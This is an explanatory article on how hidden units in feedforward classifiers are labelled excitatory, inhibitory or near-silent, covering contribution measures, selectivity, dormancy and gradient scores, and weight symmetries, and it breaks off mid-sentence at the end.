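# Excitatory, inhibitory and near-silent hidden units in feedforward classifiers: how the roles are identified and whether they are stable

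## What the three roles are

A feedforward classifier is a neural network that takes in a fixed-length list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and assigns it to one of several classes. Signals run one way, from input to output, through one or more layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a single number. In a trained classifier, some hidden units raise the score of a given class (excitatory), some lower it (inhibitory), and some hardly respond to any input (near-silent).

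The three-way scheme combines ideas from neuroscience and from research on interpreting networks, detecting unfamiliar inputs and units that stop responding. No single study established it, and it is unclear whether its parts belong together. The split may describe how a network arrives at its answers, or it may mostly reflect the activation function, the training recipe and the researcher's choice of measure.

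### A classifier with one hidden layer

The simplest case has a single hidden layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an open online textbook, illustrates it with four inputs, five hidden units and three outputs, where every input feeds every hidden unit and every hidden unit feeds every output. Hidden unit *j* computes

$$h_j = f(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here *x* is the list of inputs and *w_j* the list of the unit's incoming weights. The dot means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. The bias *b_j* is a constant that shifts the sum. The whole quantity in brackets is the pre-activation, *f* is the activation function, and the result *h_j* is the unit's activation. The output layer then gives each class *k* a score, its logit:

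$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j v_{kj} h_j + c_k$$

The number *v_kj* is the outgoing weight from hidden unit *j* to class *k*, and *c_k* is the bias of that class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_k}}{\sum_m e^{\text{logit}_m}}$$

The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights and biases by small amounts to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Nobody assigns roles to the units, so any roles they have afterwards are a by-product of training.

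Without an activation function, the hidden layer would add nothing, because the two layers of weights multiply out into one, as the textbook shows. The network could then do no more than a linear model, in which raising an input either always raises the output or always lowers it. The risk of death rises as body temperature moves away from 37 °C in either direction, so a linear model cannot represent it. Two hidden units can, if one is active only above 37 °C, the other is active only below, and both have positive outgoing weights to the risk score.

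Three activation functions recur in the literature. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, *z*), so it passes a positive pre-activation through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to a value between −1 and 1. Dive into Deep Learning calls ReLU the most popular choice and notes that it has largely replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers.

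How well the three roles fit a unit depends on its activation function. A ReLU unit can be exactly silent. Its activation is never negative, so the sign of its outgoing weight determines whether it raises or lowers a logit. A sigmoid unit's activation is also never negative, but it never quite reaches zero. A tanh unit's activation can be positive or negative, so a unit with a fixed positive weight to a class can raise that class's logit on one input and lower it on another. Excitatory and inhibitory are therefore much clearer labels for ReLU units than for tanh units, and the example below uses ReLU.

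### Contribution, and the definitions that rest on it

A unit's contribution to a class, for one input, is the unit's activation times its outgoing weight to that class's logit. *DICE* (2021), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, calls this product the "unit contribution". In *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Yang (2026) define a weight's contribution as the class's output with the weight in place minus its output with the weight set to zero. For weights that feed directly into the logits, this difference is the same product of weight and activation. Each logit equals the sum of the contributions to it plus the bias.

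A hidden unit's activation shows what the unit responds to, but not how it affects the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call the first the unit's receptive field and the second its projective field, terms borrowed from the study of vision. ReLU activations are never negative, but contributions can have either sign, so a strongly active unit may be suppressing an output. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes the same distinction. For each input, it gives a unit one activation score but a separate relevance score for each class, since later layers may use the unit differently for each.

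With that in hand, the definitions are short.

- An **excitatory unit** for a class is one whose activity raises that class's logit relative to the logits of the other classes.
- An **inhibitory unit** for a class is one whose activity lowers that class's logit relative to the others.
- A **near-silent unit** is one whose activation is zero or very small on almost all inputs in a stated sample, where "very small" depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

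Excitation and inhibition describe how a unit affects a particular class, so the same unit can excite one class and inhibit another. Near-silence describes a unit's activity on a sample of inputs, without reference to any class. A unit that contributes little to a class is not necessarily near-silent, since it may be highly active but have a tiny outgoing weight to that class.

### Four units, three classes

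This example uses a classifier with three equally frequent classes and four ReLU hidden units, P, Q, R and S. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Unit | Mean activation on inputs of class 1, 2, 3 | Outgoing weight to class 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.4 |
| Q | 0.1, 1.8, 1.6 | −1.2, 0.5, 0.6 |
| R | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.9, −0.4, −0.5 |
| S | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 |

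An outgoing weight stays the same from input to input, so multiplying it by a mean activation gives the mean contribution exactly. For the logit of class 1 the results are these:

| Unit | On class-1 inputs | On class-2 inputs | On class-3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3.00 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Q | −0.12 | −2.16 | −1.92 |
| R | +0.0009 | +0.0009 | +0.0009 |
| S | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Sum | +2.08 | −2.81 | −2.57 |

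Unit P is active on class-1 inputs, where it adds 3.0 to the class-1 logit and lowers the other two. It is therefore excitatory for class 1 and inhibitory for classes 2 and 3.

Q has a strongly negative weight to class 1, but it is barely active on class-1 inputs and subtracts only 0.12 from the class-1 score. On class-2 inputs it subtracts 2.16. Anyone who looked for inhibition of class 1 using only class-1 inputs would probably dismiss Q as near-silent. Averaged over all three classes, Q is the most active of the four units, at about 1.17 compared with 0.73 for P. A unit that suppresses a class is active on inputs from other classes, so the sample has to include them.

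Q's work matters to the outcome, too. Suppose all the output biases are zero and an input produces exactly the average class-2 activations. The softmax then gives class 1 a probability of about 2.5%. Delete Q, and class 1 comes out with the highest logit of the three, so the network gets the input wrong. On an average class-1 input the network gives class 1 about 95%, and deleting Q changes almost nothing. (The four units do not separate class 2 from class 3. A working classifier would need further units for that.)

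R is near-silent. Its outgoing weights resemble a weaker version of P's, so it would excite class 1 if it became active, but at an activation of 0.001 it adds only 0.0009. Sorting these units requires both outgoing weights and activations, because R would be grouped with P based on weights alone, and the activations show that R is idle but not that P and Q have opposite effects.

S subtracts 0.8 from all three logits on every input. Since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, S has no effect on the prediction. This is why the roles are defined by a unit's effect on a class's logit relative to the other classes. Under these definitions, S is neither excitatory nor inhibitory for any class, though it is clearly not silent.

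In a network with several hidden layers, the products are harder to interpret because an early unit's outgoing weights lead to other hidden units, and its effect on a logit depends on how those units transform the signal. Melander and colleagues dealt with this by using a gradient-based method to estimate contributions inside ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, over 50,000 photographs. In the early layers, channels (groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image) tended to make positive and negative contributions of similar size. In deeper layers, channels leaned more to one sign, which suggests the labels fit best near the output. However, their main analysis measured contributions to whichever logit was highest for each image, so a positive sign there means support for the class the network predicted for that image, not for one fixed class.

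### Where the words come from

The terms "excitatory" and "inhibitory" have been used for artificial neurons since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple neuron-like units could perform logical calculations. In their scheme, a unit became active when enough excitation reached it, and some units had to inhibit others. In the later networks that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes, the terms apply to connections, which are excitatory if their weight is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.

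In the brain, "excitatory" and "inhibitory" usually describe whole cells because of Dale's principle, which holds that a neuron releases the same set of transmitters at all its synapses. Most neurons can therefore "broadly" count as excitatory or inhibitory to all the cells they contact (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025, *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*).

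Even in biology, most but not all neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory. According to *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons*, almost all neurons in the cortex either release glutamate and excite or release GABA and inhibit, but researchers have found a surprising number of neurons elsewhere that release transmitters with opposing effects. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* notes that the effect of a connection also depends on the downstream receptors, and that glutamate can either excite or inhibit in the fly.

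Artificial units don't have to follow this rule. P has a positive weight to class 1 and negative weights to classes 2 and 3, which a neuron obeying Dale's principle could not have. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, count this among the most notable differences between artificial units and real neurons, and explain that designers usually leave the principle out because it impairs learning. They also built networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations that learned as well as standard ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that starting each unit as one type or the other is not enough to keep the populations separate, because unconstrained training flips the signs of the weights over time. Their networks are recurrent, with signals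 that loop back, but ordinary training doesn't protect the signs in a feedforward network either.

Requiring each unit's outgoing weights to share one sign would do little to limit what a network can represent. Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues (2025) remark in *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* that one can impose this rule by at most doubling the number of neurons. In the example, two copies of P would be enough: one keeps the weight of 1.5 to class 1, and the other keeps the two negative weights.

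A unit whose outgoing weights all have the same sign can still excite some classes and inhibit others. For example, a unit with outgoing weights of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0 is purely excitatory in the biologist's sense, but it inhibits class 1 in the sense used here because it raises the scores of the other two classes much more. A result from Ghosh and colleagues may reflect this. They trained spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, to locate a sound, and took the most active output unit as the answer. Networks made entirely of excitatory units were roughly 30% less accurate than balanced ones. When only the hidden units had to be excitatory, accuracy did not drop.

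### Three separate questions

The lines of research behind the scheme examine different parts of a network. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a "dead-neuron fraction", the share of hidden units that are effectively unused, and computes it from activations alone. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, interpret small networks from the signs of their weights and biases, without examining activations. Contribution methods need both weights and activations. A finding from one line of research does not necessarily apply to the others, and a claim about roles might mean any of three distinct things.

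One question is whether the roles can be measured in a way that leads two people with the same network to assign each unit the same role. They could disagree about unit Q, because its label depends on which inputs they use.

Another question is whether the roles matter to the decision. S makes a steady contribution of −0.8, which can be measured precisely, but the prediction would be the same without it.

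The last is whether the roles recur when someone retrains the network from different random starting weights. They might not, because a second run could avoid classifying class-2 inputs as class 1 without a unit like Q, by learning a lower bias for class 1.

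## How the roles are measured

There is no standard procedure for sorting hidden units into the three roles, but one can assemble a procedure from published measures. For a classifier with a single hidden layer, the steps are these:

1. Run the trained network on held-out inputs (inputs it did not see during training) from every class, and record each hidden unit's activation on each one.
2. For each unit, compute the firing frequency, which is the share of inputs that give an activation above zero, and the mean activation for each class.
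3. Set aside the units that are silent or nearly silent, by a stated threshold.
4. For the remaining units, combine activations with outgoing weights to find which classes each unit raises and which it lowers.

Only the last step uses the outgoing weights, so only that step can separate excitatory units from inhibitory ones.

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) studied the hidden units of a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units, with 64 units in the first and 16 in the second. For each unit, they averaged all the training images that switched it on and, separately, all those that left it off, which gives a rough picture of what the unit detects. They then treated the weights from the 16 units to the ten digits as evidence for or against each digit. One unit strongly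 supports the digit 3 and another opposes it, while the digit 6 has some of the most negative weights. They did not multiply the weights by activations, though, so a large negative weight from a unit that seldom fires would look more important than it is. Their term "suppression feature" means the average of the images that leave a unit off and does not refer to suppressing a class.

### What a unit responds to

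To summarise a unit's class means in one number, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here *μ_max* is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and *μ_−max* is its mean activation across all other classes. For ReLU units, this class selectivity index ranges from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

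In the four-unit example, P has an index of (2.0 − 0.1)/(2.0 + 0.1), or about 0.90. Q responds most to class 2, at 1.8, and averages 0.85 over the other two classes, so its index is about 0.36. R and S both have an index of 0, although R is idle and S is active on every input. Flipping the sign of every outgoing weight would turn P from excitatory to inhibitory for class 1 but leave all four indices unchanged.

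The index also tends to be low for units that suppress a single class. Among ten digits, a unit that suppresses only the digit 3 should ideally respond to the other nine. If it responds to all nine equally, its index is 1/17, or about 0.06. A search for units with a high index would miss it, even if it is important. Morcos and colleagues similarly note that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. In their MNIST network, the index barely predicted the damage from removing a unit (correlation 0.095).

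Papers also compute selectivity in different ways. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the top class with the mean over all classes, including the top one. With that formula, P scores 0.46 instead of 0.90, and no ReLU unit in a three-class network could score above 0.5.

The same unit can score very differently on different measures. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using about 720,000 images that it classified correctly. These included the selectivity index and precision, which is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. Of the 2,239 units they examined in one layer, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

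One unit in another layer looked like a detector of monarch butterflies by both measures, with a precision of 0.98 and an index of about 0.92. But the 60 images that activated it most included only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies in the sample, and 72 butterflies gave it an activation of zero. When Gale and colleagues chose the activation threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

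They conclude that precision and the selectivity index are misleading, and that hit rates and false alarms are a better guide. That seems right, but the 99% figure depends heavily on how rare the class is, since the sample had about 580 other images for every butterfly. At the best threshold, the unit's hit rate minus the share of other images above the threshold was 0.82, so at most 18% of the other images exceeded it. The unit's activation therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether an image shows a butterfly, even though the unit is a very poor butterfly detector on its own.

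In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) propose that each hidden unit is a small classifier whose evidence counts only in combination with that of other units. For each unit, they measured the share of each class's images that activated it. In an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, most units in the first two layers responded to some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, a unit responded either to nearly all the images in a class or to none.

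The researchers then built classifiers out of the units. Suppose Q fires on 10% of class-1 inputs, 95% of class-2 inputs and 90% of class-3 inputs. If Q is on, Bayes' rule gives class 1 a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95 + 0.90), or about 5%. If Q is off, the probability is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05 + 0.10), or about 86%, so a silent unit also provides evidence about the class. Davel and colleagues multiplied such estimates over all the units in a layer, as if the units were independent, and picked the most probable class. They also made one version that used the exact pre-activations instead of the on/off states, and another that used both.

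They tested this on a network with six hidden layers that classifies small pictures of clothing. In the later layers, all three versions were about equally accurate, and they matched or slightly beat the network. Knowing which units are on is therefore enough to recover the class in those layers, and the exact size of the activations adds almost nothing. In the first layer, the combined version did best. The pattern was similar for sigmoid units, which they counted as on when the activation was above 0.5. However, these classifiers don't use the outgoing weights, and the network never computes such probabilities, so the experiments show what information the units carry but not necessarily how the network uses it.

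### Finding the silent units

Firing frequency is the simplest measure of silence, and mean activation can't replace it because very different firing patterns can have the same mean. R's mean of 0.001 could come from an activation of 0.001 on every input, or from an activation of 1.0 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest. R counts as near-silent in both cases. In the first, it would add only 0.0009 to the class-1 logit on each input, which is unlikely to change the answer. In the second, it would add 0.9 on that one input, which could be enough to change it.

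The most common measure in recent work uses the mean. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a unit's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_j = \frac{\text{mean}\,|h_j|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \text{mean}\,|h_i|}$$

*H* is the number of units in the layer, and a unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. In the example, the layer average is 0.725, so P scores 1.01, Q 1.61, S 1.38 and R 0.0014. (Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under this formula they average 1.)

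The threshold is a matter of choice. Sokar and colleagues used 0 in their first analyses, then 0.025 and 0.1. They preferred 0.1 for resetting dormant units because it gave the best performance in their agents, which learned tasks such as video games by trial and error. That is a sensible way to choose a threshold for resetting, but it doesn't show whether a unit with a score of 0.09 plays a part in a classifier's decisions. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.01. R is dormant under all of these thresholds except 0. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues but applies an absolute cut-off, such as an activation of 0.00001. R is not dormant under that rule.

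The score is relative, so it also depends on the other units. Adding a fifth unit with a mean activation of 300 would lower the scores of P, Q and S to below 0.025 without any change in those units.

A low dormancy score identifies only one kind of unusual unit. *Load Balancing Neurons* points out that the full distribution of firing rates also reveals units that are almost always on. A ReLU unit that is always on outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so it does no more than a linear unit would. The dormancy score would not show whether S is such a unit.

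Unresponsive sigmoid and tanh units should be identified by the slope of the activation function, not by a small activation. A sigmoid unit stuck at 0.9995 has a large activation but hardly responds to its inputs, because the slope there is about 0.0005. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, therefore count a unit as saturated when the slope is below 0.001.

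### How many inputs are enough

A unit that never fires in a sample might still fire on other inputs. If it fires on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that it stays silent on *N* independently drawn inputs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a unit never fires on *N* inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its firing rate is about 3/*N*. For 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST test set, the limit is about 0.03%.

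A sample of 10,000 images is less reliable for identifying dead units when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, it includes only about ten images from each. A unit that fires on a quarter of the images in one class, and on nothing else, would stay silent on all ten about 6% of the time, so it might look dead even if it is important for that class.

The limit also applies to only one unit at a time. If a layer has 1,000 units that each fire on 0.03% of inputs, around 50 of them will never fire in a sample of 10,000. To cover all 1,000 units at once with 95% confidence, the limit has to rise to about 10/*N*, or 0.1% for this sample. The limit also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the sample, so a unit that is silent on MNIST digits may well fire on letters.

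*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express another model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Rare features often look dead within a single batch of text, so the paper's main measure tracks each feature's largest activation over 10,000 training steps, which cover at least ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

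### Finding the sign

For units that are not silent, the obvious next step is to compute the contribution, *v_kj h_j*. But a constant contribution, such as S's −0.8, tells nobody anything about why the network chose one class over another. The mean-subtracted contribution removes it:

$$v_{kj}\,(h_j - \bar{h}_j)$$

Here *h̄_j* is the unit's mean activation over the whole sample. The result is the amount by which the unit moves the logit of class *k* away from the level it gives on average. For the logit of class 1, the example gives these values:

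| Unit | On class-1 inputs | On class-2 inputs | On class-3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1.90 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Q | +1.28 | −0.76 | −0.52 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | +3.18 | −1.71 | −1.47 |

Surprisingly, Q's contribution on class-1 inputs goes from a raw value of −0.12 to +1.28, because Q lowers the class-1 logit by 1.40 on average but by only 0.12 on these inputs. The class-1 logit is 3.18 above its average on class-1 inputs, and 40% of that difference comes from Q lowering it less than usual.

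Q is still inhibitory for class 1, because its activity lowers that logit. The sign of a unit's mean-subtracted contribution on a particular input depends on both the weight and whether the unit is more or less active than usual, so that sign alone does not identify the unit's role.

The outgoing weights also need adjusting, because a unit with equal weights to all classes would have a non-zero mean-subtracted contribution whenever its activation varied but, like S, would have no effect on the prediction. This can be corrected by subtracting the unit's average outgoing weight from each of its outgoing weights. P's weights of 1.5, −0.5 and −0.4 then become 1.3, −0.7 and −0.6, and S's all become zero. A ReLU unit in the last hidden layer is excitatory for a class if its adjusted weight to that class is positive, and inhibitory if it is negative. A weight close to zero gives no clear role, so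 this step also needs a threshold. Ablation can then provide a causal check on the result.

### Deeper layers

In a network with several hidden layers, the sign of an early unit's effect on a logit can change with the input. Take a unit A, with activation *a*, that feeds two ReLU units in the next layer. One computes max(0, *a*) and has an outgoing weight of 2 to class 1. The other computes max(0, *a* − 1) and has an outgoing weight of −3. The part of the class-1 logit that depends on A is then

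$$2a - 3\max(0,\, a - 1)$$

Until *a* reaches 1, only the first of the two later units is active, and increasing *a* raises the logit. Above 1, the second also becomes active, and further increases in *a* lower the logit. Once *a* passes 3, the logit is lower than it would be if A were silent. A therefore can't be labelled simply excitatory or inhibitory, even though the weights are fixed.

In larger, real networks, a unit's effect on an output can also change sign from one input to another. Davel and colleagues derive an equation for training updates that shows why. In a ReLU network, a path from a unit to an output contributes only if every unit along it is active, and its contribution is the product of its weights. A small change in the unit changes the output in proportion to the sum of these products. Different inputs activate different paths, so the sum can change sign.

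Researchers have several ways to score a unit like A on a given input:

| Activation of A | Change in logit compared with A silent | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

The gradient is the slope of the logit with respect to the unit's activation. It correctly gives the effect of a small change, but at *a* = 2 it is negative even though A has raised the logit overall. Gradient times activation equals the ordinary contribution for units that feed directly into the logits, but for A it has the wrong sign at *a* = 2 and is four times too large at *a* = 4.

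Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slope along the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from an uninformative baseline input, such as a black image, and change it in a straight line into the actual input. At each small step, they multiply the current gradient by the change in the unit's activation. They call the total the unit's conductance, which one can write as

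$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

where *F* is the output of interest and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the whole difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives a cheaper way to compute the same totals, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the calculation to groups of units.

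Conductance depends on the baseline. The values in the table are for a baseline where A is silent. If A had an activation of 1 there, its conductance at *a* = 2 would be −1 instead of +1. The values are also for a path along which only A changes, so conductance equals the effect of removing A. In a real network all the units change together, so conductance can differ from the effect of removal.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures with the effect of removing filters (another name for channels) one at a time from an image classifier. Over 100 images, the correlation with that effect was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They argue that the last figure is inflated, because removing a single filter is much like measuring a gradient. Activation was also a poor predictor of a filter's effect in a second network, which labels text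 as positive or negative, with a correlation of 0.19.

The text network also suggests that signs can be stable below the last hidden layer. Over about 4,000 sentences, almost every one of its 256 filters had only positive or only negative conductance, counting values very close to zero as neither, even though another hidden layer of ten units lay between the filters and the output. But this network only had to distinguish positive from negative sentiment, and a classifier with 1,000 classes leaves much more room for mixed roles.

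Relevance scores are another approach. They divide the output for one class among the units in the layer before, then divide each unit's share among the units in the layer before that, and so on. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* shows what these scores can add to activations, using a simulated network with 32 units that each detected one short DNA pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the outcome, but the network used only eight of the units that detected them. It also used eight units whose patterns had no effect on the outcome.

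Given enough data, statistical tests on the activations identified all sixteen informative units, including the eight that the network did not use. Tests on the relevance scores identified only the eight informative units that the network used. Ranking units by the average size of their scores almost always selected at least one wrong unit.

When two units detected patterns that usually occurred together, neither carried much information beyond the other, so the relevance tests needed 4,000 samples to identify them individually. With far fewer samples, the tests usually found a cluster within the pair. In a real network that predicts DNA activity in 12 cell types, the method selected 112 of 352 units. Some of the other 240 may have failed the test because they duplicate other units or because there was too little data, so failing it does not show that a unit is idle.

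### Judging inactivity by gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that low activation is the wrong test of inactivity, because what matters is whether a unit can still learn. Their measure, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces the activation with the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

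$$G_j = \frac{\text{mean}\,|\partial L / \partial h_j|}{\text{average of the same quantity over the layer}}$$

A unit is inactive if *G_j* is at or below a threshold, which they set at 0.01 in their main experiments.

Some objections to activation scores concern newer network designs. In networks where several branches merge, the activation after the merge doesn't show what each branch contributed. Normalisation layers rescale activations across a whole layer, which obscures what any one unit is doing. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero no longer means a unit is off.

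The evidence is fairly good for such networks. In a network with merging branches that controlled a simulated dog, a method that reset dormant units missed many units with small gradients and reset many with large ones. Resetting units by their gradients gave better performance, and removing the units that GraMa marked as inactive did little harm. Of 1,000 units that fell below the threshold early in training, none rose back above it. When Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with sigmoid or tanh in a simpler agent, resetting units by their activations sometimes did worse than not resetting any. Most of these comparisons used only three or four training runs, and all of them involved agents that learn by trial and error.

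The case for choosing units by gradient rather than activation is much weaker for an ordinary ReLU classifier. Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected one on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, and kept adding new classes. Resetting units helped about equally whichever way they were chosen. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a unit with a dormancy score of zero must have a gradient of zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the pre-activation, since a ReLU is flat when it is off, but GraMa, the gradient-based measure, uses the gradient with respect to the activation. That gradient depends on the outgoing weights and the errors at the output, so it can be large even for a unit that never fires.

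The two measures disagree in the opposite direction on unit S. Its dormancy score is 1.38, but GraMa would count it as inactive because it has no effect on the predicted probabilities, which makes its gradient exactly zero. GraMa's classification is better for anyone interested in the network's decisions.

GraMa can also go wrong in this respect, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network's errors shrink. A unit that serves an easy class may have a very small gradient even if it contributes heavily to correct answers, since the network already gets that class right. Determining whether a unit excites or inhibits a class requires the gradient of that class's logit relative to the others, not the gradient of the loss.

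*PRIME* (2026) calls a unit silent only if its activation and the gradient of the network's output with respect to it are both very small, because a dormant unit may still receive a substantial gradient that is moving it towards a useful role. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit stagnant if the ratio of its gradient to the size of its incoming weights is below a quarter of the layer's average. It also tracked the shares of stagnant, dormant and GraMa-inactive units in the same networks, and the three shares followed different trends. A reported percentage of inactive units therefore means little without the definition and threshold used to calculate it.

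## Which roles survive rewriting the same network

Two networks can have different weights and produce the same outputs for every input. If a unit is excitatory in one and its counterpart is inhibitory in the other, the label depends on the choice of weights rather than on the function the network computes. A few lines of algebra can test this for each activation function.

### Tanh and sigmoid units

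Reversing the sign of the input to tanh reverses the sign of its output. For a unit with pre-activation *z* and outgoing weight *v*, this means that

$$v\tanh(z) = (-v)\tanh(-z)$$

A tanh unit with pre-activation 2*x* − 1 and an outgoing weight of 1.5 has an activation of 0.76 at *x* = 1, so it contributes 1.14. If the pre-activation is changed to −2*x* + 1 and the outgoing weight to −1.5, the activation becomes −0.76, but the contribution is still 1.14. The two versions also agree at every other value of *x*, so the sign of a tanh unit's outgoing weight is a convention. Every weight from a tanh layer to a given class could be made positive without changing any output.

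Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, flipping signs and reordering units turns one into the other. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if another unit has the same incoming weights and bias, possibly with every sign reversed. With four hidden units, there are 16 sign patterns and 24 orderings, so 384 such networks compute each function. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), Charles Fefferman later extended this kind of result to tanh networks with several hidden layers, under some technical conditions.

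In a network with one input and one output, a flip reverses the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, so the sign of their product stays the same. That sign shows whether the unit's contribution rises or falls as the input grows. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, prove that the number of "rising" units separates these networks into distinct groups, and that one cannot move gradually between groups without making a unit redundant. With two or more inputs or outputs, the groups merge into one, so an image classifier, which has hundreds of inputs, has no such fixed count.

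The sigmoid, *s*, has a similar symmetry, because *s*(−*z*) = 1 − *s*(*z*). It follows that

$$v\,s(z) = v - v\,s(-z)$$

Suppose a sigmoid unit has an outgoing weight of 2 and an activation of 0.9 on a typical input, so it adds 1.8 to a class's logit. Flipping the signs of the unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation to 0.1. If its outgoing weight also becomes −2 and the class's bias rises by 2, the total is still 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A usually-on excitatory unit has become a usually-off inhibitory one. Bioli and colleagues note that their results carry over to the sigmoid.

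The same flip turns a sigmoid unit stuck near 1 into one stuck near 0. These are the same unit written in two ways, and the slope test for saturation gives the same result for both because the sigmoid's slope is equal at *z* and −*z*.

Mean-subtracted contributions also stay the same when the network is rewritten. If the unit above has a mean activation of 0.8, its mean-subtracted contribution is 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2 before the flip and −2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.2 after it.

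### ReLU units

A ReLU unit doesn't allow a simple sign flip, but it does allow a change of scale. For any positive number λ,

$$v\,\text{ReLU}(z) = \frac{v}{\lambda}\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda z)$$

Since λ is positive, the outgoing weight keeps its sign. Excitatory units stay excitatory and inhibitory units stay inhibitory.

Near-silence is less robust. Unit R in the four-unit example has an activation of 0.001 and a weight of 0.9 to class 1. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 gives it an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.0009. R still adds 0.0009 to the class-1 logit, but its dormancy score rises from 0.0014 to 1.03. By the most common measure of inactivity, R is now slightly more active than the average unit. The gradient-based score, GraMa, has the opposite problem, because the same rescaling makes the gradient with respect to R's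 activation 1,000 times smaller.

A threshold on activation size therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Firing frequency avoids this problem because rescaling never changes whether a ReLU unit is on or off. Another remedy is to rescale each unit so that the squares of its incoming weights sum to 1. An active unit's activation is then the distance from the input to the unit's boundary, the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero.

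Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, use this scaling to show that when an input crosses a unit's boundary, the slope of each output changes by exactly the unit's outgoing weight to that output. For example, 1.5 ReLU(*x* − 2) is flat below *x* = 2 and has a slope of 1.5 above it. A positive weight bends the output upwards at the boundary, and a negative weight bends it downwards. The bend can be seen from the outputs without knowing the weights.

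The function does not always determine which side of the boundary the unit is active on, because

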